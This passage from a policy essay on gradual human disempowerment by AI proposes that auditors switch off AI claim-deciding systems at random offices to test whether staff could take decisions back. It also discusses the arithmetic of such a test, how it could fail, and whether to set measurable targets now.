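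> The agency may use AI to decide claims only while its staff could take over all these decisions within 30 days of an order from parliament or a court. For the next three months, they must be able to decide at least 80 percent as many claims as in 2025, with no more errors per claim. The national audit office tests this each year by switching off the AI systems in randomly chosen offices without warning. It must be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of offices would pass, and parliament rules on the result.

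The audit office could reach that level of confidence by testing 29 offices, provided they all passed. If the agency had 290 offices of equal size and received as many claims as in 2025, working at 80 percent in a tenth of them for three months would delay about 0.5 percent of its yearly claims. The changeover would delay more claims.

Working backwards from the criterion gives at least three measures:

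- **Practice for staff.** Suppose the agency decided a million claims in 2025 and an official can decide 2,000 a year. It needs 400 trained officials to reach 80 percent. If each must decide 200 claims a year to stay competent, the agency has to leave 80,000 claims, or 8 percent, to people.
- **Independence from suppliers.** The agency keeps its records and rules in a form that staff can use without the AI system, and its contracts let it switch the system off at any time.
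- **Legal authority.** Parliament and the courts can order a takeover, and a reserve fund pays for the extra staff.

If officials make mistakes in 10 percent of claims and the AI system in 4 percent, having officials decide 80,000 claims a year to stay in practice causes 4,800 extra mistakes. The agency could avoid many of these by having the AI system check each claim after an official has decided it. But officials who expect to be corrected might take less care, and their skills could still fade.

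The criterion can also fail when agencies share resources. Five agencies might each pass by relying on the same 400 reserve officials, but they couldn't all switch off their AI systems at once. Auditors would have to test several agencies together to detect this.

A more serious problem is that staff could pass the test while following rules that an AI system had written. They would decide every claim by hand, but perhaps no minister would understand why the rules favoured one group over another. The audit office could extend the test by asking officials to draft a change to the rules without AI and predict who would gain or lose.

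Even the extended test would cover only the government's control over its agency. A dictatorship with well-trained officials and no elections could pass it. In a democracy, voters might still have little influence if politicians relied on AI systems to decide what to offer them.

Passing is therefore weak evidence that people have kept their influence, but failing is much stronger evidence of a problem. An agency whose staff can't take over has lost an ability that parliament may need, whether or not the loss counts as disempowerment.

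### Whether to set targets now

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people must be able to detect and quantify disempowerment to address it. The EU Code goes further for manipulation by requiring measurable tiers, even though Google describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent". The Code's signatories recognise the importance of precaution when the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. A supporter of early targets could add that if people are already losing the ability to reverse decisions, they may lose it before researchers agree on how to measure it.

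Climate policy offers some support for this view. Governments agreed on a 2°C limit in 2010, before the carbon budget became a standard tool, and scientists have kept revising the budget since.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment needs more exploratory research and a formal framework that clearly defines it. Methods for detecting it could then improve as the concept became clearer. The paper doesn't oppose targets, but its argument gives sceptics a reason to delay them, since any target set before the concept is defined would have to rest on a guess.

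A badly chosen criterion could waste effort and hide the problem. If a government required people to make 70 percent of its decisions, agencies might hire clerks to click "approve" on whatever the AI system recommended. The statistics would suggest that people were in charge, even though the clerks learned nothing about the cases. Researchers might spend years measuring clicks because they mattered under the law, and agencies that had built their reporting around the figure would resist replacing it.

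The climate precedent is also weaker than it first appears, because people still disagree about what to measure for human influence. Governments could already measure temperature when they set their climate goal, even though they didn't know exactly how much CO2 it allowed.

This objection is much weaker against a test of whether staff can take decisions back. The test doesn't depend on a theory of how people lose influence, and a failure points to something the agency can fix. Even if fears of disempowerment turn out to be exaggerated, the country will still have public services that can survive a computer failure. A government could therefore require such tests now and publish broader indicators without setting limits on them until researchers know which changes make decisions harder to reverse. Supporters of early targets could reasonably object that, with no limit on their use of AI,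 agencies might hand over most of their decisions before then.
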